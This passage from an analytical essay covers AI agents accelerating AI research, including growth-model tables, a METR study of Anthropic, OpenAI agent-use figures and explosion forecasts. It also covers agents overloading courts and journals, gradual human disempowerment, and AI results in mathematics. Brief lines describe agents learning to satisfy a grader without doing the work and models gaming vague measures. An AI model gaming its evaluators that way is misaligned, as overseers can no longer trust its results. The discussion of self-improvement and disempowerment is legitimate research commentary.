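E is research effort and A is the capability of the best AI. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the effort. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as AI improves. If effort stays constant, capability grows by the same percentage every year when β is zero, and by a shrinking percentage when β is above zero.

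Suppose agents do the research, so that effort (E) grows in step with capability (A). Replacing E with A gives a progress rate of A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(λ−β). Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in every case. The fast case has λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, and the slow case has λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8.

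| Doubling | Fast case | Slow case | Fast case with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Third | 7.9 | 18.2 | 13.8 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 22.4 | 14.8 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 27.6 | 15.8 |
| Total | 41 | 95 | 69 |

Even in the slow case, agents become 32 times as capable in about eight years. In the fast case they reach that level in less than half the time, and later doublings keep getting shorter, so quickly that the formula gives infinite capability after 64 months. No real process does that, so a shortage of chips, electricity or something else would eventually have to slow the improvement.

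The last column shows how much the result depends on computing power. AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens, and a million agents with good ideas still have to share the same chips. Suppose effort is the square root of labour times computing power. If computing power stays fixed, effort grows with A^0.5, so quadrupling the labour only doubles the effort. This halves λ from 0.8 to an effective 0.4, which is below β, and the fast case becomes a slow one. Agents can partly escape this limit by finding ways to run the same experiments with less computing power, which has the same effect as buying more chips.

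### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether agents are speeding up AI research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, code output, spending on agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

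METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general score for AI models that Naam used to compare benchmarks with real work. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

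METR is confident that Anthropic didn't achieve this by increasing its training compute more quickly than before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI supplied about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. AI would then be making the company's research about 1.6 times as fast.

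Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. Those using its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the estimate they had given a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering quick Slack polls, and because one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

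METR's result also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had finished training but not released. Mowshowitz accepts that, judging by the released models alone, progress could have jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

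The estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks that software can check, where agents improve fastest. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it thinks the index has sometimes understated practical gains.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.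 Those are reasonable grounds, but the cuts leave the public relying on the judgment of a team that disagreed internally about what the evidence meant.

METR at least seems willing to contradict Anthropic. It concluded that the company's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models and free use of them.

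We can't tell from a doubling of the pace which column of the table Anthropic is in. Even in the slow case, progress speeds up for a while if effort grows much faster than capability, as it does when researchers first start using agents heavily. Suppose effort rises 12-fold while capability only doubles. With the slow-case numbers, the percentage growth rate is multiplied by 12^0.5 / 2^0.8, so it about doubles. Once everyone uses agents fully, effort can grow only in step with capability, and the doublings get longer again. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

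### What agents do at OpenAI

Agent use at OpenAI has been growing fast enough to produce that kind of temporary boost. The company published figures in September and November 2026. Some of the October numbers come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article about the November report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running continuously.

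| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's use per day | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Use per day at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

Before June, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours than their agents did. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. The dollar figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are presumably lower. $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, as much as a very well-paid employee costs.

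OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do as much as the full team without agents, agents multiply each person's work by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. That is far below the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's polls. It is probably also more accurate, because staff had to weigh agents against something else they need, although the choice was hypothetical.

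The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, according to the company. Some teams that hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments now see fewer visitors, and one has stopped holding them. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) reports that researchers can now test an experimental tool in a day instead of several. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, so it is hard to know how many of the extra experiments are due to agents. More experiments also don't necessarily mean faster progress, since people may now be running ones that weren't worth the trouble before.

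People still supply most of the ideas. When asked about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the researchers who worked on safety and on post-training (the stages after a model learns to predict text) said humans came up with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. Pre-training researchers said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text agents wrote between January and August. One pre-training researcher still felt better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

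OpenAI's models show less acceleration than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The comparison probably understates the acceleration because the two periods overlap.

Another OpenAI measure suggests a sharper change. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, whose half-life model appeared earlier, worries that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text. The measure also leaves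 out gains from reinforcement learning, which produced most of OpenAI's progress while log-perplexity was flat.

OpenAI now treats its models as serious contributors to AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also says that in September it reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

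### Harder ideas and higher costs

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that any of this will lead to an explosion, according to a summary of their argument on Noahpinion, the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith. They agree that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the one before. They also estimate an economic model of the loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the formula above, that means β is well above zero, so λ has to be large for the doubling times to shorten.

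METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, and saw no strong diminishing returns. But the study doesn't show that progress got cheaper, since a company can keep its training compute growing at the old rate while spending far more on agents.

A company can also keep paying more for progress as long as its income grows faster than the cost. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, and would occur even if neither company's growth sped up. Growth this fast can't fund increasingly difficult research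 for very long, since three more years at the 2026 rate would multiply revenue by 512.

In September 2026 Ramez Naam made four arguments against an imminent intelligence explosion: agents could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet of any acceleration. METR's study, published two months later, contradicts the last argument, at least for Anthropic. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks have also risen since, though agents still fail at most four- to eight-hour tasks without help.

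Dwarkesh Patel argues that a vast increase in the number of researchers will counter diminishing returns. Once AI matches the best human researchers, he argues, each copy will work about ten times as fast as a person, day and night. Each copy would then do 42 times as much in a 168-hour week as a person does in a 40-hour one (10 × 168 / 40), a figure Patel puts at roughly 50. The number of copies multiplies this further. This is a good reason to expect E to rise enormously, but it doesn't remove the limit on computing power, because an agent that thinks 42 times as much per week can't make a two-week training run finish sooner.

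Other objections concern whether agents can learn to do AI research. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a comment from a reader, Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that good measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. Others could be how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that advances in AI tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

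Data is another possible obstacle, because human experts might have to supply it. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared the training data and model designs available from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can develop without expertise in any other field. If that is right, agents that are good at machine learning could develop them too.

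This is persuasive about checking results, but less so about choosing what to try. A low score on unseen text shows that an idea worked only after somebody has paid to train the model, so it doesn't show in advance which of 50 ideas deserves a month of computing time. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research were bad at making this choice, and OpenAI's researchers still think they judge ideas better than their agents do. But a company with enough computing power could make up for some poor judgment by trying more of the ideas.

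### Whether an explosion is the right worry

Smith thinks people spend too much time on this debate. He argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen, and that slowing AI progress by half would only delay it, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could enforce one. He also doubts that anyone could easily tell an explosion from the progress of the past three years, which nobody calls an explosion.

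His second point is stronger, because steady progress can still have sudden effects. Smith notes that a technology usually has little effect on a job until it is good enough to be worth adopting, and then productivity in that job rises quickly. An accounting firm might see no use for an agent that gets 90% of tax returns right, but hand over most of the work to one that gets 99.5% right. If agents cross such thresholds in dozens of occupations within a few years, institutions will be under great strain whether or not progress itself speeds up.

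But a delay of two to five years matters more than Smith allows. Moving an explosion from 2028 to 2030 would roughly double the time left to prepare for it, and two years can be enough for a parliament or a medical regulator to put rules in place that would otherwise not exist. Another reason to track the loop closely, according to METR, is that extreme and dangerous capabilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly accelerated its own development. A government that knew only the average pace of the past few years wouldn't anticipate this.

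Slowing down is also difficult. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models. In one week in August, the computing power devoted to Astra fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers quickly moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

### The forecasts

The best-known forecast of an explosion is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that scenario, agents take over a leading company's coding early in 2027 and its research later that year, and by around the end of the year they are far more capable than any person. In December 2025, the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding years later, mainly because the group expected AI to help researchers less along the way.

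That help has since grown quickly, at least at Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the twofold speed-up that METR found several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, but agents are far behind the scenario according to Naam's figures for real work. Both may be right, because researchers who check their agents' work can benefit from them long before anyone could leave the agents alone for a week. The scenario's later stages depend on agents that work unchecked.

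Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, has now moved his forecast back to near its original date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November (Patel, 2026), he said companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert at over 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

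Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about the last column of the table. Both expect agents to become good at AI research, but Kokotajlo thinks better AI will then get enough extra progress out of the computing power and data already available to keep the loop going for a long time. He expects current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly as research accelerates. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to consider it likely. METR's study can't settle this, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period.

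Their estimates are closer than they look. Erdil's 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, so he would reach 50% after seeing evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. A year in which doublings kept getting shorter even as computing power grew more slowly might be enough. Both men think even a 20% chance is high enough that governments need a realistic plan.

People who expected fast AI progress have so far made more accurate forecasts. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but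 by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research have also been too low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, Mowshowitz reports, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

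Todd's results are a reason to distrust confident predictions that progress will slow, but they don't show that an explosion is likely. They cover benchmark scores and revenue, which can exceed every forecast while λ stays below β. They also cover a single 18-month period, so the forecasters may all have missed the same surprise. Only company leaders expected slightly too much, and OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 comes from that group.

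## What happens to institutions that relied on human effort

Agents can strain institutions even without speeding up AI research. Many institutions can handle the submissions they receive only because writing takes people time. A court can read every claim because most people with a grievance never draft one, and a journal can review serious manuscripts because each took somebody months. Institutions also need people to staff them, fund them and follow their rules, which gives those people some influence over what they do. An agent can draft a claim in minutes and can also do a growing share of the work that gave people their influence.

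### Why the volume used to stay manageable

Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's €1,000 deposit. If preparing a court claim takes €200 worth of the tenant's time, filing makes sense only when the chance of winning is above 20%. If an agent can prepare the claim for €2, filing makes sense at any chance above 0.2%. Tenants with strong cases who never had the time to file can now do so, but so can tenants with almost no case, and the court has to read all their claims. The effort of filing kept out busy people with good claims, but it also stopped most of the hopeless ones.

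Even a modest rise in filings can cause long delays, because waiting times climb steeply as an office nears its capacity. In the simplest model from queueing theory, cases arrive irregularly at an average of λ a day, the office can finish an average of μ a day, and some cases take much longer than others. The average time a case spends in the office, in days, is:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

For an office that can handle 100 cases a day:

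| Cases arriving per day | Average time in the office | Cases in the office at once |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | a tenth of a day | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 99.9 | 10 days | 999 |
| 120 | keeps rising | 7,300 more every year |

A 10% rise, from 90 to 99 cases a day, makes the wait ten times as long. The office still has a little spare capacity on average, but it can't save unused time from quiet days, and it has hardly any left to catch up after busy ones. At 120 cases a day the office never catches up. After a year, a new case joins the queue behind 7,300 others, which is 73 days' work. In practice, clerks would start reading faster and less carefully long before then, and some people with good cases would give up.

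A court has to answer every valid claim, so too many claims cause delays. Too many job applications cause a different problem, because employers can ignore most of them. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for ten of 100 vacancies, so that each employer gets an average of 100 applications. If agents let everyone apply for all 100 vacancies, each employer gets 1,000. There are still only 100 jobs, so applicants are no better off on average, but anyone who goes back to sending ten applications is less likely to be hired than the others. Employers also lose some information, because a carefully written letter used to be a sign that the applicant wanted that particular job. They may rely more on personal recommendations, which is bad for people without connections.

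### Reading with agents, or making submission costly again

Institutions could use agents for the reading too. In the office with 120 arrivals a day, an agent that rejected the 30 weakest cases would bring the load back to 90, and the rest would again take a tenth of a day. But if 5% of the rejected cases deserved a hearing, the office would wrongly turn away about 550 people a year. It would need an appeals process, and applicants could use agents to write appeals too. Applicants' agents could also learn what the reading agent accepts, much as models in training learn to satisfy a grader without doing the work.

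An institution can also add a new barrier to replace the effort that submitting used to take. A court could charge a deposit and return it if the claim is reasonable, though even a refundable deposit keeps out some poor people with good cases. A limit on submissions per person is fairer, but it works only if the institution can tell which person each agent works for.

Törnberg proposes a more ambitious change for scientific journals, an "evaluate-to-publish" rule. Every manuscript needs reviewers, yet academic careers reward writing papers far more than reviewing them. The system has survived because research took a lot of effort and researchers felt they owed each other reviews. Agents don't have this sense of obligation, and they can produce papers without adding any reliable reviewing. Under the proposed rule, whoever operates the agents would earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial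 decisions, and would spend credits on submissions in proportion to the reviewing they need. If each paper needed three reviews, an operator who submitted 100 papers would owe 300 reviews. In the queueing model, reviewing capacity would then grow with submissions.

Törnberg acknowledges that people might game the credits by colluding or writing superficial reviews, and that newcomers could find it harder to get in. The proposed remedy, reviewing the reviews, adds more work, and nobody knows yet whether it would be worth it. Törnberg wants to find out by running matched groups of agents under different publishing rules, and presents MoltJournal, a journal for research agents, as an example of how to make such rules programmable.

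A backlog can also build up inside a laboratory when agents help produce hypotheses faster than the laboratory can test them. Suppose a biology group used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and had the staff and equipment to test them all. If agents that read the literature raise the number to 40 while the equipment stays the same, the group adds 30 untested hypotheses a month, or 360 a year.

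A long list of hypotheses does less harm than a long list of court cases, because scientists can throw out the bad ideas and may end up testing better ones than before. But this works only if somebody can tell which ideas are good without testing them all, and agents did badly at that in the open-ended research experiments.

### People's work as a source of influence

Institutions may also stop needing people, and better ways of handling the volume would not help with that. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. People influence the economy and the state partly through explicit means, such as votes and purchases, and partly because these systems can't function without them. If AI gradually replaces people in these systems, the paper argues, both kinds of influence weaken, and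 the loss could become irreversible.

Companies need workers, so they pay wages, which workers spend on things that companies compete to produce. If agents do most of the work, this link between what workers want and what companies produce weakens, even if nobody gets poorer. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income, and the economy then grows tenfold while total wages stay the same, so that wages fall to 6% of income. Workers can buy as much as before, but their spending determines a far smaller share of what the economy produces. A manager who kept people in charge of decisions that agents could make faster would also risk losing customers to a rival who let agents decide.

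Until recently, people made nearly all of a society's stories, jokes and political arguments, and other people decided which ones to pass on. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce a growing share of this material. Ideas could then spread because they exploit people's weaknesses, even if they harm the people who adopt them.

A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, and if enough workers go on strike, the government usually has to negotiate. A government that taxed a few AI companies and staffed its offices with agents would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil states are a partial precedent. Many political scientists think governments funded by oil revenue answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them, though researchers have long disputed how strong this effect is.

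These changes could also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence public debate and legislation, and the new laws could reduce people's influence further.

One good reply is that people's influence doesn't come only from their labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are a powerful voting group and own a large share of the wealth. If people own the companies that run the agents, they could live well on the profits and direct the companies as shareholders.

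Ownership is only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to be among the institutions that drift. Pensioners also live in societies that still need workers, most of whom expect to become pensioners themselves. Their example shows that some people can keep their influence without working, but not that a whole population can. However, voting rights and property law are much harder to remove than a job, and a government that tried to remove them while it still needed people's cooperation would face opposition.

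Agents could also give more influence to people who have little now. Without one, the tenant in the earlier example would have faced the landlord's lawyer alone or, more likely, done nothing. An agent could help someone appeal against a refused benefit or find out about a planning decision before the deadline for objections. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing "AI delegates" that represent people's interests. Agents make claims easier to file, which overloads the court but also makes it more accessible. A court that simply blocked AI-written claims would avoid the overload but lose the gain in access.

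How much an AI agent helps a tenant in a dispute with a landlord depends on what the landlord has. If both have equally good agents, the tenant gains, because the landlord already had a lawyer. If the landlord can afford a thousand agents and the tenant only one, the gap between them could widen. It also matters whether the tenant's agent works for the tenant, since the company that built it may have other interests.

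Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account of gradual disempowerment leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that slows it. Jedlička thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without noticing and fighting back. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the withdrawals that make it fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will soon replace everyone could cause a political crisis before AI can do so. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity".

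That seems right about the early stages. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance would get harder the longer people waited. The two arguments are more compatible than Jedlička suggests, since both imply that people have the most leverage while institutions still depend on them. Most institutions clearly still depend on people, and the employment studies in the earlier section on organisations found no mass displacement. In mathematics, though, agents can already do much of the work that gave mathematicians their standing.

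### Mathematics as the fastest test so far

Mathematics has changed faster than any other academic field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted those that people and AI systems had solved. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. AI also solved problems that a single counterexample could not settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

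Much of the volume arrived on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

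Reading the papers takes far more work. If a referee needed a month for each one, all 722 would take 60 years of full-time work. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times, notes that many of the papers are over 100 pages long and that mathematicians will probably need years to work out what they contain. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

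#### Checking

A computer can already check a mathematical proof written in Lean, the language used in the Navier–Stokes project. A person only has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what it should, so a longer proof no longer takes more work to referee.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, or about 250,000 pages, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek business newspaper that summarised a report in the Guardian. Someone who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library announced after one day that they had full confidence in the proof, as the journalist Jesse Singal recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman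 Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*. Singal also describes a sceptic who kept insisting that the proof was flawed and found a large audience online. Very few people could judge the dispute, so most had to decide whether to trust the maintainers.

Lean can also check large numbers of submissions from the public. On 26 November, an 18-year-old engineering student in France launched Left to Solve, a website that lists 57,410 open problems. Anyone with a coding agent can set it to work on one. By the following Monday the site's count had reached 2,616 solutions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. No journal could have refereed that many papers over a holiday weekend. Most of the submissions address much lesser problems than the Riemann hypothesis, though, and many of the site's problems come from a catalogue of number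 sequences.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. On Left to Solve, agents have produced valid proofs of questions that somebody had translated into Lean incorrectly, and the site lists these separately. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof (The Economist counted 127 problems, or 34%), but when they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Comparing two statements is still much less work than reading a 100-page proof.

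A correct proof may also teach people very little. In AI Fails' *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI proof of a problem they had failed to solve when younger. They suspected it was correct but couldn't see the intuition behind it or keep track of the notation, and eventually found it easier to prove the result again from scratch. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says in the Guardian's report that the ideas in the AI proofs she has examined are hard to find, and that somebody now has to make the proofs clearer.

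AI results in mathematics vary a lot in how well people can understand them. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two of Alpöge's. In July, Alpöge used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Mathematicians quickly understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The second result, a month later, was a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, grids of plus and minus ones with special properties, but it came with no indication of how AI had reached it.

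The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the editorial advisory board of the preprint server arXiv, suggested treating OpenAI's papers like a notebook left by a dead mathematician, which others now have to make sense of. The comparison describes the new job well, although a human mathematician's notebook would be unlikely to contain as much work as OpenAI's 722 papers.

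In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them would find many uses, some practical, and gives this as one reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field. He also mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding to AI models too.

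#### Credit

Mathematicians have mostly earned jobs and reputations by solving problems, so it matters who gets the credit when an agent solves one. Left to Solve credits the contributor, the agent and the model. The people whose ideas the model used are harder to identify. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes an unusual trick he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun. He found the trick, along with that paper and a later one that extended it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", but a hiring committee that counts solved problems would not see his contribution to them.

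Mathematicians have also become more secretive. Ending a paper with a list of open questions used to be generous and good for one's reputation. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* reports that some researchers have stopped doing this so that bots can't collect the questions, while others publish before they are ready so that AI doesn't beat them to a result. The Indian Express reports that PhD students in India are nervous about discussing unfinished work. The dispute over whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof drew on unpublished work has probably added to this secrecy.

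This secrecy could hurt the field even if every AI proof is correct. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that AI is using up good open problems, which people can't easily replace. Anyone can invent endless questions, such as asking for some very distant digit of pi, but very few are hard enough to require new ideas and easy enough for people to make progress on. If the people best able to think of good questions now keep them to themselves, the shortage will get worse.

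#### Careers

Three graduate students at MIT, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. Respondents were asking themselves whether to stay in the field at all. About 70% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics since mid-July, and only 9% more likely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. The Indian news channel Aaj Tak gives more of the results:

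| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will make permanent university posts harder to get | 76.3% |
| Less motivated to work on hard problems | 76.5% |
| Worried that research funding will move from universities to AI companies | 69% |
| Dislike using AI for research | 54.8% |

Many use it anyway. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), about 17% of the respondents pay $200 a month out of their own stipends for the top ChatGPT subscription, mostly because they fear falling behind. They are in a similar position to the job applicants who have to send 100 applications because everyone else does.

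The survey probably overstates the gloom. It began as a questionnaire in one department, meant to support a letter to the university about the trouble AI was causing, and then spread. Worried people had more reason to fill it in, and those who said they were less likely to stay may not leave. But almost everyone answered before the October release and the Riemann proof, so the mood may well have worsened since.

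Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* is based on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress in July, before most of the results in this section. Many were optimistic and expected AI to keep complementing their work, at least for a while. But Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize, was already convinced that AI would very soon be better than professional mathematicians at what they currently do. He was about to join OpenAI's safety team.

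Nobody has settled what mathematicians should do instead. More than 300 people came to a hastily arranged meeting at the Royal Society in London in late October, and another 700 joined online. One of the organisers, Jon Keating of Oxford, wonders whether the field will become like particle physics, where hundreds of researchers work together to understand a result. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, cried when OpenAI's release solved many problems he had been working on, but he now sees a chance for mathematicians to spend more time explaining their subject to other scientists, teachers and the public. Either change would require universities to reward people for explaining results they didn't find. Universities would also need another way to train students. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science worries that students could use AI to get publishable results without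 ever learning to solve problems themselves.

#### Influence

Mathematicians have also tried to influence the AI companies. After the Navier–Stokes proof, more than two dozen Fields medallists and over 8,000 colleagues signed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They objected to companies using open problems to test new models, because this could close off lines of research without producing new methods or understanding. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI's model went on producing proofs while the mathematicians debated.

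OpenAI consulted nine mathematicians about how to publish the October results and promised to fund conferences to help people understand them. VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged a combined $15 million to a fund for mathematicians. But TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which says the advisers began their first statement by saying that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models at all. The association called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Aaronson replied that the association doesn't speak for the whole field, though he also wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better.

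So the mathematicians affected how OpenAI released the proofs, but not whether it kept producing them. Kulveit and colleagues would predict roughly this for a profession whose work a company can do without. A boycott would have been a serious threat when the company needed mathematicians to find the proofs, but it is a weaker one now that the company mainly needs them to explain and admire the results. Mathematicians are unusually easy to replace, however, because there are few of them and no law requires their consent. A company would need a government's permission to replace judges or doctors.

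## Whether law and government can keep pace

Unlike mathematicians, who could only ask AI companies to behave differently, governments can order them to. The common worry is that governments will act too late.

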